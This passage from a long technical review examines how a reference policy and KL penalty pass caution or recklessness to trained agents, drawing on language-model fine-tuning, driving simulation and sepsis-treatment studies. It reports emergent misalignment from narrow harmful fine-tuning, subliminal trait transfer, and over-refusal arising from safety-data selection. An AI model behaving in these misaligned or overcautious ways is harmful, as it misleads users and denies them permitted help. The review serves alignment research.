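A penalty of 0.03 halved the spread of bad behaviour to general questions, while the model still fully learned the harmful medical answers. At 0.3 and above, the model learned little of either. A moderate penalty can therefore preserve some of the reference policy's safety outside the training domain without blocking the training, but only within a narrow range. Most of these figures come from a single training run, so small differences between them mean little.

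Kaczér and colleagues also tested whether the KL penalty hinders learning on harmless tasks. In one task, the model had to simplify arithmetic expressions in which the symbols had swapped meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. On the three versions with swapped symbols, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 0–1% to 30–38%. With the KL penalty, accuracy stayed at 0% or 1%. When the symbols kept their usual meanings, the model scored 48% with the penalty and 37% without it.

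The penalty did no such harm on a second unfamiliar task, answering questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The original model scored 0%, ordinary fine-tuning 41.6% and penalised fine-tuning 44.6%, so a starting score of zero does not explain the harm in arithmetic. A likely explanation is that the original model did not strongly favour any answer in Faroese, whereas in arithmetic it gave nearly all the probability to a different answer from the one being trained, so the penalty for changing it was much larger.

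Adding safe examples to the training data was more selective. Kaczér and colleagues chose harmless answers to which a misaligned model assigned much lower probability than the original model did, and mixed them in at 5% of the data. This reduced misalignment on general questions by 94% on average, while the model still learned the narrow harmful task and the swapped arithmetic. Many of the highest-ranked examples were refusals, which the researchers removed because training on them made answers to general questions less coherent. Searching for the data that best protects safety can therefore favour refusals, which is one way a model can become too cautious without any penalty.

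A KL penalty may protect a model only while it is applied. According to Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues (2026) also suppressed emergent misalignment with a KL penalty, but found that the bad behaviour spread after a little further training without it. Their explanation is that becoming generally misaligned takes a smaller change to the model's weights than becoming misaligned in only one domain, and gives a more stable result. The penalty prevents that smaller change while it is active, but further training without the penalty can still produce it.

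### A penalty that fades during training

Timing matters in subliminal learning, a related problem in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output that never mentions the trait. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher model to love a certain animal and had it write solutions to school mathematics problems. They discarded wrong solutions and any that named the animal. They then trained a student model, identical to the teacher but without the instruction, on the rest.

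Across five small models, ordinary fine-tuning made the student more likely to name the animal when asked questions such as what its favourite animal was, raising the probability by an average of 3.32 percentage points. The remedy added a KL penalty for departing from the student's original behaviour. The penalty stayed at full strength for the first of three passes through the data, then fell steadily to zero by the end of training. This cut the average rise to 0.85 points. The gain in mathematics accuracy hardly changed, at 22.2 points compared with 23.0 without the penalty, although one Llama model's gain fell by 7 points.

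A penalty applied only at the start also worked well, but one that grew towards the end did worse than a constant one. Yanagisawa and colleagues suggest that a late penalty comes after the student has acquired the trait.

An early penalty can affect the final policy even after it has faded to zero, but only because real training stops before reaching the best policy for its final objective. The experiment's reported figures probably overstate how long the protection lasts, because they average the trait's probability over the whole of training, including the first third, when the penalty was at full strength.

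In this experiment, the teacher's data pushed the student toward an unwanted preference for an animal, while the penalty for departing from the reference policy preserved the student's earlier preferences. Such a penalty might likewise keep an agent's attitude to risk close to the reference policy's, whether that policy is more cautious or more reckless than the demonstrations. However, the experiment tested only harmless preferences and a habit of answering in French, not attitudes to risk.

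### Reasoning models trained without a penalty

Training for mathematics and programming often uses a weak penalty or none. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, note that DAPO, a training method for reasoning models, dropped the penalty to improve performance, while another method, ProRL, kept it but periodically reset the reference policy. Stronger penalties lowered final accuracy when Kaczér and colleagues trained a small model on school mathematics by reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose from 66% to 91% with no penalty, to 88% at β = 0.1 and to 78% at β = 0.3, but fell to 61% at β = 1.

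Even when a penalty is present, it may not be the usual one. Many reasoning models are trained with GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question. The standard penalty changes an action's log-probability in proportion to ln(P/Q), where P is the agent's probability of taking the action and Q is the reference policy's. Liu and colleagues show that GRPO's version uses 1 − Q/P instead. The two expressions are nearly equal when P and Q are close. But if the agent takes an action half the time and the reference policy takes it 1% of the time, the standard expression is 3.9 and GRPO's is 0.98. GRPO's penalty therefore does much less to discourage actions that the reference policy rarely takes.

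Averaging GRPO's version over the agent's own actions gives

Σ P(a) · ( 1 − Q(a)/P(a) ) · ∇ ln P(a) = −Σ Q(a) · ∇ ln P(a)

where ∇ denotes the direction of change in the model's weights. The first part of the sum vanishes because the probabilities always add up to 1. What remains is the gradient of KL(reference ‖ agent), the reversed penalty discussed under offline learning. For a single decision, GRPO's penalty should thus pass on less of a reference policy's caution about a worthwhile gamble than the usual penalty does but, at small β, more of its recklessness.

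Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, tested whether models stay safe after this kind of training. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming, where a program checks the answers and the reward doesn't depend on safety. They gave the models about 1,400 harmful requests from five sets, and a separate model judged whether each response was harmful. On average, the rate of harmful responses fell by 3 percentage points after reinforcement learning. In two models that had learned mathematical reasoning by imitating worked examples, the rate was 25 points higher than in the model they started from.

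Results differ greatly between starting models, which the averages don't show. The table gives the share of harmful responses to 1,000 requests from the largest set. Where a cell has two figures, they are for two differently trained models.

| Starting model | Before | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 63% | 53%, 38% | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26% | 28% | – |
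| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 14% | 15%, 17% | – |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 10% | 16% | 28%, 50% |

The two models without instruction tuning were the most harmful before reinforcement learning and remained so afterwards. Training on mathematics did not make them safe, nor did it make the fairly safe models dangerous. We would expect this if an agent inherits its safety level from its starting point, although these models also differ in size and training data.

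Reinforcement learning may have preserved the 32-billion-parameter model's safety partly because it taught the model so little, which weakens the contrast with imitation. The model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%, whereas imitation raised it to more than 91%. The smaller models are better evidence. Qwen2.5 7B improved from 65% to 78% on the same problems, and its rate of harmful responses rose by only 2 points.

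Cho and colleagues explain the result with the formula for the best KL-penalised policy. Let s be the probability that a way of answering is safe and g the probability that it succeeds at the task. Writing w = exp(g/β), the change in safety is

change in average s = Cov(s, w) / average w

where the covariance and the average are taken over the reference policy's answers. If safety and success are unrelated, the covariance is zero and safety stays exactly where the reference policy had it, whether that was high or low.

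This condition is fragile at the penalty strengths in use. Cho and colleagues set β to 0.0001 for the smaller models and 0.001 for the larger one in their training runs. At β = 0.0001, the best policy would multiply the odds of an unsafe way of answering by e^10, or about 22,000, if it succeeded just a tenth of a percentage point more often than a safe one. If training had reached that policy, tiny chance relationships between safety and success should have produced large swings in safety. The penalty therefore probably explains little of the stability they observed. More plausible explanations are that the training contained no harmful requests and that it stopped while the models were still close to where they began.

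The runs used a tiny penalty, so they do not show what happens at exactly β = 0. They also measured only harmful responses, so a model that had begun to refuse harmless requests would have looked safer on this test.

### How starting weights preserve caution

Even without a penalty, a model can stay close to its starting policy during training because it learns only from answers it produces itself. If it gives a certain kind of answer once in a million attempts, and training collects 100,000 attempts, that kind of answer will probably never appear and so never be rewarded. Nicolicioiu and colleagues observed that models do stay close to their starting policy without a penalty, which fits this explanation.

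The running example shows how strong the effect can be. With two actions and the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each step changes the agent's log-odds of gambling in proportion to

P · (1 − P) · ( r(gamble) − r(safe) )

where P is its current probability of gambling. When P is small, the steps are small too. Adding up the steps shows that an agent that starts by taking the good gamble 2% of the time needs about nine times as much training to reach 50% as one that starts at 20%. An agent that starts at 0.1% needs about 18 times as much again. If P is zero, it never learns to gamble.

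The influence of the starting weights therefore fades with training, whereas a reference policy under a fixed penalty has a lasting effect. Given enough training without a penalty, both the cautious and the reckless student would always take the good gamble and never the bad one. If training stops early, each keeps much of its initial attitude to risk, which an engineer who looked only at the finished models could easily mistake for the effect of a penalty.

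When two actions earn the same reward, as with the coding agent that skips backups, the reward on average pushes the agent towards neither, so its habit persists apart from random drift. Much of a model's safety behaviour may persist in this way during training on mathematics, because the reward neither strengthens nor weakens it. But nothing protects that behaviour if a later reward favours risk.

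Evidence from fine-tuning on examples, without a penalty, also suggests that the starting model shapes how safety breaks down. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models on narrow harmful data and scored how harmless their answers to individual questions were. From a model's internal activity on each question before fine-tuning, they could predict between 20% and 50% of the variation in these scores. The scores also correlated at about 0.3, on a set of 320 questions, with those of the original pretrained model, before any instruction tuning.

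A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about 9% of the variation, and some questions may be more likely to draw harmful answers from any model. The result concerns which questions draw such answers, not how cautious a model is overall. But it suggests that traces of a model's earliest training remain after safety training, in the model that a later penalty would use as the reference.

### The comparison nobody has made

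None of these experiments varied only the caution of the reference policy. Kaczér and colleagues changed the strength of the penalty but always used the same safe original model as the reference. Cho and colleagues compared starting models with different rates of harm, but each model served as its own reference policy, and the models also differed in size, data or skill.

A direct test would need two reference policies with equal ability and different caution. Suppose one refuses 60% of harmless requests that sound alarming and the other refuses 5%. Each serves as the reference for one agent, and both agents have the same starting weights and β, and a reward that gives 1 point more for answering than for refusing. At β = 0.5, the best agents would refuse 17% and 0.7% of such requests, respectively. At β = 0.05, both would almost never refuse.

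Repeating the test with the starting weights swapped would show how much of any difference came from incomplete training, because the best policy does not depend on where training begins. Researchers would also have to measure both harmful answers and attitudes to gambles, since results in the Mistral experiment showed that refusals and risk aversion can move in opposite directions.

Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model to several chosen levels of risk aversion, and each version's choices closely matched its target. Two of those versions could serve as the reference policies in such a test.

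## Learning from cautious and reckless people: driving and medicine

Researchers can measure a car's speed, following distance and crashes directly, so driving studies come closer than language-model studies to showing what an agent learns from its demonstrators. An agent can copy their caution, their conventions (such as who goes first at a junction) or their lack of skill. All three affect how often it crashes, so a change in the crash rate alone does not show which one caused it.

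### Thirty minutes of recorded driving

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained driving agents by self-play, in which copies of one policy control every road user in a simulator. Each run began from a nine-second traffic recording in the Open Motion Dataset, released by the robotaxi company Waymo. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the place where its road user's recorded path ended, and lost 1 point for colliding or leaving the road.

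The researchers then cloned the movements of the car that carried the recording equipment, from 200 recordings totaling 30 minutes of driving. They used the clone as the reference policy in a reversed KL penalty with β = 0.075, and trained each agent on 20 billion simulated steps, or about 63 years of driving.

For the main test, the agent replaced the car that had recorded the data in 10,000 unseen scenes, while everyone else repeated their recorded movements. The replayed cars could not brake or swerve in response to the agent, so some collisions were unavoidable. A collision counted as the agent's fault if the other vehicle was in front and the agent was moving towards it.

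| Recorded driving behind the reference policy | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no penalty) | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

At-fault collisions fell by two thirds with 30 minutes of data, but the share of successful trips hardly changed because the agent left the road more often. It may have inherited this from errors in the recorded data. The simulator allows only certain steps of speed and steering, and when the researchers replayed the recorded drives in those steps, the car left the road 1.2% of the time.

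With 10 minutes of data, at-fault collisions fell but total collisions rose, because collisions that were not the agent's fault rose from 0.6% to 2.5%. A hesitant car could produce this pattern, since a replayed car behind it will not brake to avoid it. But the clone completed only 24% of trips when it drove by itself, so the agent may just have learned bad driving from it.

The size of the benefit is somewhat uncertain. An appendix gives an at-fault rate without a penalty of 0.5–1% for agents trained on 50,000 scenes, which would leave little room for improvement. But the main results and a separate count of 213 at-fault collisions both support a rate of 2.1%.

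The remaining crashes were also milder. With the penalty, 2.0% of at-fault collisions changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, down from 23.3% without it. Serious injury becomes much more likely at that level. Severe crashes fell from about 50 in 10,000 scenes to about one. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because the reported average speed change for the unpenalised agent, 2.1 metres per second, is too low to fit the reported shares, which imply an average of at least 2.6.

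### Waiting instead of squeezing through

In one scene, the unpenalised agent drives through narrow gaps between other vehicles, while the penalised agent waits for them to pass. Cornelisse and colleagues judged from videos that penalised agents also kept longer following distances, cut in less and gave way at junctions. The penalised agents' trips took 6.4 seconds on average, compared with 3.8 seconds without the penalty. The penalised agent's position along the route differed from the recorded driver's by 5.6 metres on average, compared with 13.3 metres for the unpenalised agent.

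The unpenalised agent could drive like this without preferring risk. Training discounted rewards by 1% per step, so reaching the goal was worth 0.68 points after 38 steps and 0.53 after 64. If a crash would happen at the moment the faster car would otherwise arrive, an agent that maximised this reward would accept a crash risk of up to 11% to save 2.6 seconds. No sensible driver would accept that risk, and nobody intended the agent to. The reward gave too much weight to saving time relative to safety, and the recorded driving partly corrected this.

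An agent that waits for other cars could be cautious, or it could be following a convention about who goes first. One test that helps to separate these explanations used copies of the same agent to control all the traffic. There, 30 minutes of human data cut collisions from 1.0% to 0.2%. The copies share conventions whether or not those conventions are human, so the drop suggests that wider safety margins helped, though human data might also help the copies settle on one convention.

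The other test used the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths. In replayed human traffic, the penalty reduced at-fault collisions from 4.9% to 2.6%. In traffic controlled by simple rules for keeping a safe distance, it reduced them only from 3.8% to 2.8%. For agents trained on 10,000 scenes instead of 50,000, the rate in rule-based traffic was 3.2% without the penalty and 3.5% with it. General caution should help in both kinds of traffic, so a good part of the benefit probably came from fitting in with people. However, the rule-based cars could also react to the agent, which may have prevented some collisions that the more aggressive agent would otherwise have caused.

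A reference policy can pass on conventions. Leal (2026), in *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, trained agents on small two-player games with many equally good strategies. In three-card Kuhn poker, a player can bluff with the lowest card anywhere from never to a third of the time without giving a perfect opponent any advantage, as long as the rest of the strategy matches. An agent that began by bluffing 5% of the time ended at 30% when the reference policy bluffed 30% of the time. When Leal swapped the two figures, the agent ended at 5%.

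The agent that bluffs less often might look cautious, but both agents get the same average result against a perfect opponent. Choosing which side of the road to drive on is similar, since either side is safe if everyone chooses the same one. The choice matters when others have fixed habits. In Leal's games, the strategies earned different amounts against flawed opponents, and a car that keeps left where people keep right is likely to crash.

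### Who was driving the recording car?

Cornelisse and colleagues state that an expert human drove the recording car, and cite the paper that introduced the dataset. That paper, *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* by Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021), does not identify the driver in its main text. It refers to the positions of "our autonomous vehicle" when it describes the roads covered.

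Waymo's *FAQ* contradicts the claim. It says that the company's open data mixes manual and autonomous driving without labels, so users cannot tell the two apart. Waymo's page on the motion dataset says the same. The 30 minutes of "human" data may therefore include driving by Waymo's own software. If so, some of the caution that the agents picked up came from safety margins chosen by engineers rather than from ordinary drivers.

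The recordings may also make the driving look calmer than it was. Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, compared the dataset with robotaxis that they filmed from a helicopter in Phoenix in 2023. The dataset contained fewer short gaps between vehicles and less abrupt braking than the helicopter footage. One possible reason is that Waymo's processing smooths each vehicle's path using both earlier and later measurements. But the robotaxis' software had also changed since the dataset's release in 2021, and the cities differed, so Zhang and colleagues do not attribute the difference to a single cause. An agent trained to copy smoothed paths could learn to drive more gently than the recorded drivers did.

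### An earlier study with a simpler reward

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, had tried the same approach on a smaller scale, with 200 training scenes and 30 minutes of driving from the same dataset. The agent's only reward was 1 point for reaching the goal. A crash removed the car from the scene, so the agent lost only the chance to earn that point.

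In 10,000 new scenes with replayed traffic, the penalty reduced collisions from 27.3% to 14.65% and raised the share of cars that reached their goals from 67.4% to 76.3%, but cars left the road more often (9.25%, up from 7.0%). After watching 50 scenes, Cornelisse and Vinitsky attributed the fall in collisions to the agents anticipating other drivers better and keeping more distance from them. Keeping more distance looks like caution, whereas anticipating other drivers concerns convention, and they did not measure how much each contributed.

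The extra off-road driving is closer to copied clumsiness. Replaying the recorded actions in this simulator took the car off the road more than 12% of the time, and the agent left the road more often as the researchers strengthened the penalty. Training with the reward corrected many of the clone's bad actions, but not all of them.

A demonstrator's lack of skill can matter most in an emergency. *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) covers oversteer, in which a car's rear tyres lose grip and it turns more sharply than the driver intended. Few people handle this well, so good demonstrations are nearly impossible to collect. A cloning term therefore pushes the agent to copy the driver's mistakes, even where a better action would earn more reward.

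A different problem arises when the reference policy has more information than the agent. *SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a large driving model as the reference policy for much smaller agents. The model received the state of the whole scene, but each agent received only its local surroundings. The agents became more humanlike, scoring 0.741 for realism compared with 0.710 for plain self-play. But if such a model slows for a cyclist whom the agent cannot detect, the agent can only learn to slow a little in every scene that looks the same to it. This would look like general caution, although the model slowed because of the cyclist.

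### When imitation makes a car less hesitant

In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) at Waymo combined imitation, through a cloning term, with a reward that strongly favoured caution. The reward penalised the car for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road, and gave nothing for making progress. They used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco and trained on the 10% of scenes that a separate model had rated most likely to end in a collision or near miss.

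The table compares this combination with cloning, with a stronger imitation method that includes practice in the simulator, and with training on the reward alone. A failure means the car collided or left the road, and progress is the distance covered along the route relative to the recorded driver.

| Training | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
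| Imitation with practice | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Reward and cloning | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

In the hardest scenes, the combination had 38% fewer failures than the best imitator. Over all scenes it had slightly more failures, though the difference was within the variation between training runs. It also covered less distance, so some of its safety may have come from driving more slowly.

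Here the reward made the agent cautious, and the demonstrators made it more willing to keep moving. In one scene, the agent trained only on reward slowed down in the middle of a junction and another car hit it from behind, while the agent trained on both reward and demonstrations kept up its speed and got through. In the self-play studies, the reward favoured hurrying, and the recorded driving slowed the agents down. In both cases, staying close to human driving brought the agents nearer to a human pace.

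Replayed traffic also complicates these comparisons. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of the combined agent and found that in 15 of them, a replayed car hit the agent after the agent had left the recorded driver's path. The same happened in 6 of the 40 failures they examined for the stronger imitator. A real driver might have braked in some of these cases, so such tests can overstate the danger of driving more slowly than the person in the recording.

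None of these studies compared demonstrators who differed in caution, so none shows that imitating an overcautious driver produces a hesitant car. Researchers could test this by training one model to imitate a cautious driver from the simulator study by Singh and colleagues and another to imitate a bolder one, then training an agent to stay close to each model, with the same reward for both agents.

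### Doctors' habits and sicker patients

In medicine, it is often unclear which action is the cautious one. Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is the best-known test case for offline learning. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Too much of either can injure organs and too little can let them fail, so a doctor who prescribes low doses reduces the first risk but increases the second.

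Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, trained a policy on the records of about 17,000 intensive care admissions. They sorted patients' conditions into 750 groups and doses of fluid and vasopressor into 25 combinations. The policy chose a combination every four hours and was rewarded if the patient survived. They excluded treatments that doctors had rarely given to patients in a group, which is a form of support constraint. On average, the policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given. In a second set of hospital records, the death rate was lowest among patients whose doses had matched the policy's recommendations.

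That last comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because doctors treat sicker patients more intensively. An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose half of 1,000 patients are severely ill and the rest are mildly ill. A high dose lowers the risk of death from 50% to 40% for severely ill patients and from 10% to 8% for mildly ill ones. Doctors give the high dose to 80% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones.

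The high dose helps everyone, but 164 of the 450 patients who receive it die (36%), compared with 95 of the 550 who receive the low dose (17%). If the records omit severity, an agent that maximises survival will recommend the low dose for everyone. The matching test would appear to confirm this advice, because patients who received the low dose died about half as often. If doctors followed the advice, deaths would rise from 259 to 300.

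A KL penalty for departing from the doctors' habits limits the harm. In the table, survival earns a reward of 1 and the agent has no information about severity.

| How the dose is chosen | Deaths per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|
| High dose for everyone | 240 |
| Doctors, who can assess severity | 259 |
| Clone of the doctors, without severity | 273 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.5 | 279 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 294 |
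| Low dose for everyone | 300 |

A stronger penalty is better here, but even the clone does worse than the doctors. It gives the high dose as often as they do but lacks the information they use to decide which patients need it.

Recording severity would remove the confounding in this example, but the doctors are also overcautious with mild cases, since the high dose would help those patients too. Even with accurate estimates for each group, an agent would give the high dose to only 12% of mild patients at β = 0.1. Because it improves their survival by only two percentage points, the agent would not give most of them the high dose until β fell below 0.009. A penalty strong enough to protect patients from a confounded estimate can therefore also preserve a habit that leads to avoidable deaths.

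Real datasets fall between these extremes. Komorowski and colleagues used many vital signs and laboratory results, which capture much of the severity of a patient's illness. But patients in the same group can still differ, and a doctor at the bedside may notice pallor or confusion that nobody recorded.

### Knowledge that the reward leaves out

The doctors' example also supports inheriting caution. People may avoid an action because of something they know that the designers left out of the reward. A driver who hangs back near a parked van may be thinking of children who could run out from behind it. If the simulator contains no such children, the driver's caution only wastes time there, and a test in that simulator cannot show the value of that caution.

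The driving studies give this argument some support. The sparse reward in the 2026 study gave safety far too little weight relative to time, and half an hour of recorded driving partly corrected this. Cornelisse and colleagues note that GIGAFLOW, an earlier self-play project, needed nine separately tuned reward terms, along with other techniques, to produce cautious and natural driving. The combined agent at Waymo learned traffic rules from its demonstrators, although the reward did not include them. The transfer was incomplete, as the agent still ran some red lights.

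The argument's strength depends on how much harm the reward might omit. In the running example, the good gamble averages 0.7 points more than the safe action. Suppose the designers suspect that each disaster carries a further loss of 10 points that the reward omits. Avoiding the gamble is then right only if they are more than 70% sure of the omission. If the missing loss could be 100 points, they need to be only just over 7% sure. Deferring to a cautious demonstrator therefore makes most sense when a rare disaster could be far worse than the reward indicates.

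However, Cornelisse and Vinitsky say it is unclear whether a KL penalty can make up for missing parts of a reward. Some of the caution it passes on may also be useless to the agent. A two-second gap behind the car in front allows for slow human reactions, which a computer does not have, but it also allows for worn tyres and wet roads, which affect both human and computer drivers.

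## Setting the safety level independently of the demonstrator

Engineers often have to work with whatever demonstrators they can find, but they may still want to choose how safe the agent will be. To test whether a training method allows this, they can train two agents with the same method and settings, one on the cautious demonstrator and the other on the reckless one. The method passes if both agents end at the safety level the engineers chose. The ordinary KL penalty fails this test. At β = 0.5, the cautious student takes the good gamble 7.6% of the time and the reckless student 97%, so disasters follow 0.76% of the cautious student's decisions and 9.7% of the reckless student's.

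Researchers have tried changing the training objective, changing the reference policy and adjusting the finished model. None of their experiments compared demonstrators who differed only in caution, so the arguments for and against each method depend partly on calculation.

### Learning the whole range of outcomes

An ordinary value estimate is an average, which can be the same for a steady return and a gamble. O-RAAC, the method introduced in *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause, 2021), instead estimates the whole distribution of returns, and learns from recorded behaviour alone. Its critic, the network that estimates values, takes a situation, an action and a level between 0 and 1. The level is a share of runs, and the critic outputs the return that this share falls below. For the good gamble, the right output is −10 at every level below 0.1 and 3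 at every level above it. Averaging the outputs over levels from 0 to 0.1 gives the CVaR at 10%, and the agent learns to maximise it.

An agent that trusted this critic everywhere would run into the usual offline problem of overrated, untried actions. O-RAAC therefore builds each action from two parts:

action = cloned action + λ · correction

One network imitates the records and outputs the cloned action. A second network, trained on the CVaR, outputs a correction scaled by λ. Armengol Urpí and colleagues intend the caution to come only from this correction.

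The method passes the test only if the correction can be large enough. Suppose that 30 mph has the best CVaR on a street where one recorded driver went 20 mph and another went 45. If the correction cannot exceed 5 mph, the students settle at 25 and 40 mph. If it can reach 15 mph, both settle at 30, but each then depends on the critic's estimates for a speed that its demonstrator never tried.

A small experiment without a demonstrator shows how much caution can reduce the average return. A simulated car had to reach a goal quickly, and each step above a speed limit carried a 20% chance of losing 25 points. A risk-neutral agent accelerated as hard as it could and averaged 79.8 points, but only 15.6 in the worst tenth of runs. An agent trained on CVaR stayed below the limit and scored 48.0 on both measures, so its average was 40% lower. Another risk-averse method, which modelled returns as a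 bell curve, underestimated the danger and scored about the same as the risk-neutral agent.

For the offline tests, the researchers took D4RL records of three simulated robots and added random penalties for risky movement. The halfcheetah, for example, had a 10% chance of losing 70 points on each step above a set speed. The table gives the average return over the worst tenth of runs.

| Records | Demonstrator | Clone | Risk-neutral agent | O-RAAC |
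|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah, medium skill | 9 | 10 | 66 | 214 |
| Halfcheetah, expert | 100 | 260 | 556 | 595 |
| Walker, medium skill | −56 | −84 | 31 | 751 |
| Walker, expert | 1,028 | 345 | 773 | 1,172 |
| Hopper, medium skill | 674 | 727 | 1,008 | 1,416 |
| Hopper, expert | 827 | 774 | 606 | 980 |

O-RAAC did better than the demonstrator on every dataset, so it did not simply inherit the demonstrator's exposure to penalties. It also needed the cloned action, without which its scores ranged from −55 to 474.

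The walker and hopper results allow a rough version of the test, because each robot faced the same penalties with both sets of records. On the walker, the demonstrators' scores were 1,084 points apart and the students' were 421 apart. On the hopper, the demonstrators' scores were 153 points apart and the students' were 436 apart, but the lower-scoring demonstrator's student scored higher. The choice of records still made a large difference, although these demonstrators differed in skill as well as caution.

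Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Distributional Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the main problem is the cloning network, which cannot separate the records of several demonstrators, some of whom performed poorly. Their method, UDAC, clones with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an action remains. They report better results than most earlier methods on risk-sensitive robot tasks. But UDAC keeps the same formula for the action, so the action still depends on the demonstrator even when the clone is more faithful. Given records from both drivers, UDAC's clone would propose 20 or 45 mph, where a cruder one might propose a speed in between, and the correction would start from that speed.

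### Training on the worst answers

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) brings CVaR into RLHF. In each round, the model writes a batch of answers and a reward model scores them. Training uses the whole batch at first, because the model also has to learn what a good answer looks like, and then narrows to a chosen share of the lowest-scoring answers, such as 40% or 20%.

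In one task, GPT-2, a small early language model, had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. On the most negative openings, its average sentiment score was −2.61 before training, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after risk-averse RLHF. The risk-averse model also wrote less toxic continuations of online comments. It was slightly worse than the ordinary RLHF model at predicting well-written positive reviews, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 47.4 compared with 44.3.

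Each batch mixes many prompts, so the lowest-scoring answers probably come mostly from the hardest prompts. The results therefore show that the model handles bad openings better, but they are weaker evidence about rare lapses on ordinary requests.

The KL penalty remains part of the objective, because training subtracts it from the reward of each selected answer. In the running example, the good gamble has a CVaR of 1.375 at a level of 80%, so an agent that ignored the demonstrator would always take it. But with the penalty at β = 0.5, the best reckless student takes it 98% of the time and the best cautious student almost never does.

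That gap is even wider than under the ordinary KL penalty. When a policy rarely gambles, its few wins all fall among the best fifth of outcomes, which the objective leaves out, but its disasters always count. The gamble therefore looks far worse to the cautious student than to the reckless one. At a level of 10%, both students almost never gamble, so the method can pass the test at a strict setting and fail badly at a moderate one.

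### Separate limits on harm

Safe RLHF, a method by Dai and colleagues, instead limits harm directly. One model scores how good an answer is, another scores how harmful it is, and training keeps the average harm score within a set limit. Chaudhary and colleagues object that very safe answers can offset harmful ones. For example, nine answers with a harm score of −2 and one with a score of 15 average −0.3, which satisfies a limit of zero. Limiting the number of serious failures rather than the average score avoids this.

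Engineers can enforce a limit on disasters by subtracting a penalty from the reward for each one and raising the penalty until the student meets the limit. Suppose the limit is one disaster per hundred decisions. At β = 0.5, the reckless student needs a penalty of 29 points per disaster, which reduces its use of the good gamble from 97% to 10%. The cautious student uses the good gamble 7.6% of the time and already meets the limit without a penalty, so the two students end up using it at similar rates.

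If the engineers allow five disasters per hundred decisions, the reckless student gambles 50% of the time and the cautious one still gambles 7.6% of the time. A limit can therefore stop a student from inheriting a demonstrator's recklessness, but it doesn't correct excessive caution. That may be all the engineers want where disasters are serious and missed opportunities matter little.

The charge has to adjust to each student, because with a fixed charge of 29 points, the reckless student would gamble 10% of the time and the cautious one about once in 4,000 decisions. The same problem affects any fixed change to the reward, including OpenAI's safe-completion reward, if training also uses a KL penalty.

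### Averaging several reference policies

Engineers can also penalise the agent for deviating from each of several reference policies, giving each policy its own weight. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* that this is equivalent to using one combined reference policy. The probability of each action in the combined policy is the weighted geometric mean of its probabilities in the original policies, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

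With two actions, the geometric mean averages the log-odds. The log-odds of gambling are −3.89 for the cautious demonstrator and 2.20 for the reckless one. Weighting them equally gives −0.85, so the combined policy gambles 30% of the time. At β = 0.5, its student takes the good gamble 63% of the time and the bad one 19%. With the reversed penalty, the combined policy is the ordinary average of the two demonstrators' policies, which gambles 46% of the time.

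Engineers can choose weights that set the risk level anywhere between those of the two demonstrators. Giving the reckless demonstrator 16% of the weight produces a reference policy that gambles 5% of the time, and giving it 64% produces one that gambles half the time. Whatever the weights, the reference policy gambles between 2% and 90% of the time, although the reward can still move the student outside that range.

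To use the weights this way, engineers must know how cautious each demonstrator is. If they give equal weight to nine cautious people and one reckless one, the combined policy gambles 3.6% of the time, a rate that reflects whom they happened to recruit.

The geometric mean also gives every demonstrator a veto, because, as Aminian and colleagues point out, a response gets zero probability if any reference policy gives it zero. One person who never gambles can therefore keep the agent from ever gambling, but the veto can also rule out a cautious action such as waiting, if one driver never does it. With the reversed penalty, the combined policy can do anything that any demonstrator does.

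### Moving the reference policy or removing it

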